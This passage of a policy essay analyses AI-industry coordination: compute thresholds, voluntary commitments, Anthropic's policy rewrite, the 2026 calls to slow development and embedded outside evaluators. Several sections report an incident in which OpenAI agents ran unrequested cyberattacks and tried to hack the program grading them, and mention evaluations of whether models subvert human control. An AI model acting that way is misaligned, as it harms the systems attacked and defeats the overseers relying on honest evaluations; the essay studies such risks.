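The main objection is that the thresholds become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, abilities that take 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer could build an equally dangerous model while staying well below the American threshold. The California Legislature anticipated this in the findings of *California SB 53*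 (2025), warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The revenue test also exempts companies with little income from the main duties, however large their models are.

Thresholds can also become too broad. As companies spend more on computing, ordinary models cross a threshold that once covered only the most advanced ones. People who worry about cheap but dangerous models want to lower the number, and people who worry about burdening ordinary products want to raise it. That disagreement protects the existing number, since everyone can at least predict that it will stay. Updating the number on fixed dates would keep some of this predictability. The EU has partly addressed the problem by letting the Commission change its threshold without a new act of parliament.

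### Pre-emption and delay

Federal law can override state law, and AI companies have often asked for one national rule. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, a few days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order to limit state regulation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal them.

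Congress had not decided on federal legislation when Amodei outlined his own proposals for it in November 2026. Two members of Congress, one from each party, had released a draft Great American AI Act, under which the government would license private auditors for large developers. The state laws let a company comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but Illinois allows this only if the federal standard requires audits at least as strict as its own. A federal standard with weaker audit requirements would therefore leave the Illinois duties in place unless Congress explicitly overrode them.

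In Europe, delay has mostly affected parts of the AI Act other than the rules for general-purpose model developers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, which began in August 2025, or the Commission's power to fine them, which began a year later. Even so, repeated changes to the timetable can weaken a law as a focal point, because a company that expects another postponement has less reason to think its rivals are preparing to comply.

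### How well companies kept their promises

Seven companies signed a set of voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, before the Seoul summit. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

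The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, or 8 of a possible 48 points. Those 8 points all went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while the other eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to disclose details of their security. Some signers also build few models of their own and have less to protect. The scores are best read as a measure of what outsiders can check, which still matters because rivals depend on the same public information when deciding whether to keep their own promises.

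Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, and the top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. If the cascade had spread real commitment, late adopters would have behaved much like early ones. The pattern looks more like Responsible Care, where a company could look as responsible as its peers by joining, even if it wasn't. But the early signers were also the largest AI developers, with more staff to do the work and more reason to publish it. The study can't show how any company would have behaved if it had never signed.

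*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies wrote after the Seoul summit. It rated each from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, with "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will". The companies' totals ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52 percent. The companies have thus not adopted many of each other's best practices, although all of them are public.

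The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies' conduct more broadly. For its December 2025 index, a panel of experts reviewed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or slightly lower. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. These grades depend on the panel's judgment and on the institute's idea of good conduct, but Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no indicators also show a wide gap between the leading companies and the rest.

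### Clauses about rivals and the 2026 rewrite

In the first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace the history of this clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection.

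On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's essay, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

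According to Williams and Freund, the starting point of Anthropic's policy changed more than its condition for adjusting safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals lagged. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. If two companies both followed the old rule, they would begin with strict safeguards and keep them, since neither would see the other lag. If both followed the new rule, they would begin with weaker safeguards and wait. In a stag hunt, the payoffs and equilibria are the same under either rule, but the companies start in different equilibria.

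The conditions for returning to the strict equilibrium are hard to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their overall level of safety, and delay until it does.
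- If one competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more than Anthropic's own, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The second condition sets a tipping share of 100 percent, so one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about its competitors, which it may not have if they keep their safety work private.

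Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Governments had done less than it hoped. Anthropic might be unable to provide some of its planned safeguards for later models on its own, since stopping the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies. Finally, the capability thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a trial ends, stronger models are available.

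The third reason matters most for coordination. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would act together when a model crossed a threshold. They can do that only if everyone can see when this happens. AI developers turned out to be in the same position as Barrett and Dannenberg's players who didn't know where the danger line was. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy made the problem worse because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic into expensive measures, which gave the company an incentive to keep saying that the evidence was unclear.

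The retreats could be a cascade in reverse, in which each company relaxes its commitments because others have. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic widened its clause, OpenAI added one six months later, and Anthropic rewrote its policy ten months after that. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

But the rising cost of safeguards would also explain these events. In the running example, suppose that half of a developer's rivals have comparable safeguards, so that x is 0.5. If the safeguards for today's models cost 2, the developer earns 5 − 2 = 3 by keeping them. If those for much stronger models cost 9, it would lose 9 − 5 = 4 by adopting them, even though no rival has changed anything. Anthropic's actions fit this explanation, since it kept the safeguards it already had, which it said it could afford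 alone, and withdrew its promises about more expensive ones. None of the twelve companies is known to have withdrawn its framework altogether. The evidence for a reverse cascade would be clearer if other companies dropped safeguards they could easily afford and cited Anthropic's example.

State law now sets some minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Illinois, for example, will require a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers can still weaken their frameworks, but they must disclose it. Publicity may help hold companies to their commitments, but it also means that every rival learns at the same time when a competitor has relaxed its policy.

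A policy's wording doesn't determine how a company will behave. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to pause even when none of the listed conditions applies. On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced a voluntary pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

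### The race to the top

In Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", one developer shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and competition then pushes others to match it. In his November 2026 essay, he gave recruitment as his main example. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. Once a few candidates had done so, he wrote, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He saw similar pressure from customers and the media.

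In the running example, recruitment could make adoption more attractive. Suppose an adopter gains up to 2 from better recruits, in proportion to the share of its rivals that have not adopted the practice, and a non-adopter loses up to 2, in proportion to the share that have. As more companies adopt, an adopter's gain shrinks by as much as a non-adopter's loss grows, so recruitment adds 2 to the advantage of adopting at every stage. The first adopter loses 4 instead of 6, and the tipping share falls from 0.6 to 0.4. These assumptions favor adoption more than Potoski and Prakash's account of pollution certificates, in which each new member makes membership less valuable and outsiders lose nothing.

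The theory has some support beyond Amodei's recollections. In May 2025, Anthropic put new filters on its strongest model to block help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI applied comparable safeguards to its ChatGPT agent two months later. These were working safeguards that cost money and sometimes annoyed customers. However, OpenAI might have added them anyway, because the two companies' models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time and OpenAI's framework already required safeguards at that point.

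Critics reply that mostly the wording spread, and the evidence on frameworks largely supports them. All twelve companies adopted the parts that were easy to write, a third left out any condition for halting development, and the scores for detail and firmness were low. Amodei's mechanism may help to explain this, because a job candidate can easily find out whether a company has a safety framework but can't tell whether the company would delay a profitable model because of it. Recruitment therefore rewards practices that are visible from outside, and a company can get much of the benefit by publishing a document. The same pressure could spread costly restraint if candidates had a trustworthy way to see it. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, a step that the White House accord of September 2026 urged on other companies too.

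Amodei acknowledges a tension in the theory. The leading company has the most influence over the others, so the theory gives a safety-minded developer a reason to stay in front, but staying in front speeds up the field. Someone who thinks speed is the main danger could accept all his claims about recruitment and still conclude that the strategy does more harm than good.

Amodei no longer thinks that publishing frameworks is enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws because little else was possible at the time. He now wants outside testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for four kinds of danger, and the government to be able to block a release. Even people who share that aim dispute the details. When a draft of Anthropic's bill leaked in October 2026, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder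 to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

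## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the spread of outside evaluators

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signers warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google.

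Another signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Before July, a researcher at OpenAI might have suspected that her counterparts at Google shared her worries. Afterward she could find their names among the signatures, and she knew that they could find hers. But the researchers had learned little about what their employers would do. The signers wanted the option of slowing down, which is less than a promise to do so, and most of them gave up little by signing.

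### Nine hours in September

Amodei took up the statement's title 46 days later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

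He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
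2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to Berkowitz's timeline, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

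"Pace the frontier" was easy to agree on partly because it contains no number. Under Schelling's "no gas" rule, each army knew exactly what to do, but two companies can both endorse pacing when one means a week's delay and the other a year's. Embedded evaluators were the most concrete item in the plan. Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Whether OpenAI kept that promise is better evidence of the companies' intentions than their endorsements are.

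### What evaluators asked for

Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, much like the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally, and the danger depends partly on whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had a stake in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds regardless.

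Six days after the essay, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep editorial control and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. Several organizations should cover different risks and be free to disagree in public. Under the conditions, companies could remove sensitive details from a report only within a time limit and for specific reasons such as security or privacy, and could not retaliate against unflattering findings. Evaluators should also see whatever a senior employee doing the same job would see, and talk to staff one to one.

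The letter welcomed posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as calls for embedded evaluators. This seems to overstate Hassabis's position, since the part of his post that Berkowitz quoted endorses the essay's direction without mentioning evaluators.

### A broader and weaker standard

On 29 September the White House published its own version, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company. As Mascellino describes it, the accord has four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of this is legally binding. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's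 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start".

The accord added Meta and Nvidia to the four companies whose leaders had spoken on 12 September, but it committed them to less. It doesn't require employee-like access for auditors, so an auditor's annual visit might satisfy it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the signers already followed several of the accord's recommendations. Microsoft did not sign, despite Nadella's post.

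### METR inside Anthropic

By 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's pledge, a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

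Anthropic also named SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture is an awkward choice by these criteria because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter advises against such commercial ties.

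METR published the first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

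This arrangement may solve a problem from the formal models, in which transparency can speed up a race if it reveals a rival's progress but helps end one if it reveals restraint. An evaluator can tell rivals that a company is keeping its word without telling them how its AI models work. But rivals have to trust the evaluator's judgment, since they can't examine the evidence.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

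OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review the company's internal tests for deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
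- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are much narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

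Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. The accord may have given OpenAI a weaker standard to settle on, as California's law may have done for New York.

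The published assignments at OpenAI concern whether models behave well, which matters for safety, but none measures how fast the company is developing AI, so a rival can't learn from them whether it has slowed down. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and formal models of pacing suggest that rivals may need to know sooner than that. OpenAI later released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. The data give outsiders some idea of the company's speed, although they have to take the figures on trust.

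### Promises and practice

The accord had no deadlines at first. The White House task force that oversees it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six signers agreed to in early December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

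| Company | Promise | Practice by early December | How the terms narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-like access for a team of evaluators | Six METR staff in its offices, with SecureBio and Accenture also evaluating | METR had to leave out most of its best evidence |
| OpenAI | The same access | Four assessors, with pilots of six weeks and four months for two of them | Limited topics, pre-approved contacts, no Slack |
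| Google and SpaceX | Their leaders praised Amodei's essay, and both companies signed the accord | Agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December | The accord doesn't require employee-like access |
| Meta and Nvidia | Signed the accord | Agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December | The accord doesn't require employee-like access |

A shared deadline means no company has to go first, and the Seoul deadline got most of its signers to publish a safety framework. But hiring an auditor is only the first step, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without an outsider having examined any of its models.

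### Cascade, shock or cheap talk

In their September endorsements, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all referred to Amodei or his essay, so they were at least responding to him, as they would in a cascade. But the order of their responses doesn't fit a threshold cascade, in which the most reluctant company joins last. Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023 but, as Berkowitz noted, had pointedly stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Yet he responded first, although one rival's essay should not have been enough to persuade someone who was waiting for others to join.

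The companies had also all experienced the same events. METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, an Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity, and congressional elections were less than two months away. These events explain why companies were receptive, but not why their leaders, who could have spoken weeks earlier, all did so within nine hours. The likeliest explanation is that both the shared events and an announcement mattered. In the running example, if public alarm made staying out less attractive and cut the net burden of the standard from 6 to 4, the tipping share would drop from 0.6 to 0.4, and an announcement that would have failed in June could succeed in September.

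Public statements of support may also have been weak evidence of what companies would do. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a rival starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a company would really slow down if the others did. If 95 percent of the companies that would slow down and 80 percent of those that wouldn't are ready to praise Amodei's essay, such praise raises the rival's estimate only to 54 percent, short of the 60 percent a developer needs in the two-firm example. Giving evaluators full access is harder to fake. If 60 percent of the sincere companies and 15 percent of the others would do it, the estimate rises to 80 percent. If access is so narrow that 80 percent of the sincere companies and 50 percent of the others would accept it, the estimate reaches only 62 percent. This is why the details of OpenAI's contracts matter to its rivals.

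Commercial interest could also explain the endorsements. As with coordinated pausing, leaders and laggards can both gain from a slowdown, whatever they think of the danger. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. However, Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If that was the real reason, OpenAI made an expensive choice for the sake of safety, which is evidence against a purely commercial motive.

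Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- Private messages from before 12 September would show whether the leaders had arranged their statements in advance. If they had, the endorsements were one joint decision and not a chain. The subscribers' antitrust lawsuit could bring such messages to light.
- If Anthropic ended METR's access, a company that had let evaluators in because Anthropic did would have less reason to keep them. A company that was reacting to the Hugging Face incident would have as much reason as before.
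- Election-season talk should have faded after the vote on 3 November. OpenAI announced its assessors 13 days later, which counts against that explanation, although the prospect of new laws outlasted the election.
- A company that delayed a valuable model because a rival had done so would provide much stronger evidence of a cascade than any statement. Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models, announced on 30 November, gives its rivals an opportunity.

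Anthropic fairly clearly influenced OpenAI on outside evaluators, since Altman said he was following Amodei's idea, but OpenAI adopted a weaker version. Neither Google nor SpaceX appears to have announced a comparable program by early December, so the cascade has been very short so far.

### The critics

On 12 September, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown would prove to be an election-season ploy or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor.

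Daring a company to slow down alone is a poor test of its sincerity. In a stag hunt, a company that wants everyone to slow down will still refuse to do it alone, because a lone adopter loses 6, and a company seeking favorable rules would refuse too. Sacks has a stronger case about steps that a company can take alone without serious loss. Altman conceded this when he said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law, and Anthropic had already committed to outside evaluators that morning.

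Whether a speed limit would favor Anthropic depends on how legislators write it. A limit that binds only the most advanced developer would let the others catch up, while one that slows everyone equally would preserve the current order and make the charge of regulatory capture more plausible. Sacks had no such complaint about the voluntary accord, and praised its signers for "accepting responsibility".

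Other critics thought the companies already had too much responsibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's defenders can reply that two of his three steps need governments and that he has asked for legislation. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that also proposes the text of the law still has a large say in its own pace.

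METR's employee-level access also raises questions about independent oversight, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR needs a company's permission to enter, and may hesitate to write a report that would lead the company to withdraw it. METR also proposed the idea of the safety frameworks whose results it now reviews. Because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, any bias or blind spot it has would affect what the public learns about both.

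METR's conduct so far is reassuring. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, so nobody has yet seen it publish a finding that would force its host to stop a valuable project. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, stressed the need for tests that others can repeat. Tests are difficult to repeat when only one team may see the evidence.

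### From volunteers to everyone

A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on the goodwill of the companies they evaluate. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. Under such a law, a company could no longer withdraw access after an unwelcome report, and its rivals would know this.

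The speed limits show most clearly why Amodei wants rules for all developers. One possibility is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Suppose developers produce a new generation of models every six months, and a three-month wait stretches this to nine. A company that waited alone would complete two generations in 18 months while its rivals completed three. If the law made everyone wait, nobody would fall behind or fear being the only one to slow down. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily.

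### China

An American law would not slow Chinese developers, so in September Amodei limited his own proposal, saying that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley cited the same danger as a reason not to slow down at all.

To illustrate Amodei's limit, suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. By then the Americans have made six months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained six months. However gently they slow down, they cannot gain more time than the lead they started with. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would therefore require a much longer lead, Chinese restraint, or Chinese developers who depend on copying American models and would slow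 down with them.

Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and must not give it away. In November, Amodei likewise wanted to keep export controls while pursuing cooperation with China on safety. The controls can lengthen the lead, leaving more room for a slowdown, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to an earlier essay of his, objected that a coalition of democracies can't govern such dangerous technology alone. It wants a United Nations process on verification, using arms control methods that can work between rivals who don't trust each other.

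According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, however, because a data center where a lab is quietly using AI to speed up its research looks much like any other from outside.

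The two governments have begun with something easier, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to establish in September while Trump hosted a Chinese state visit. It could let one side warn the other about a runaway system, or explain that an attack by its agents was an accident. It can't show whether either country has slowed down. But the two governments hardly disagree about the problem it addresses, and in Rojo Arjona and colleagues' experiment, people who had practiced on easy games coordinated better in later games where their interests diverged.
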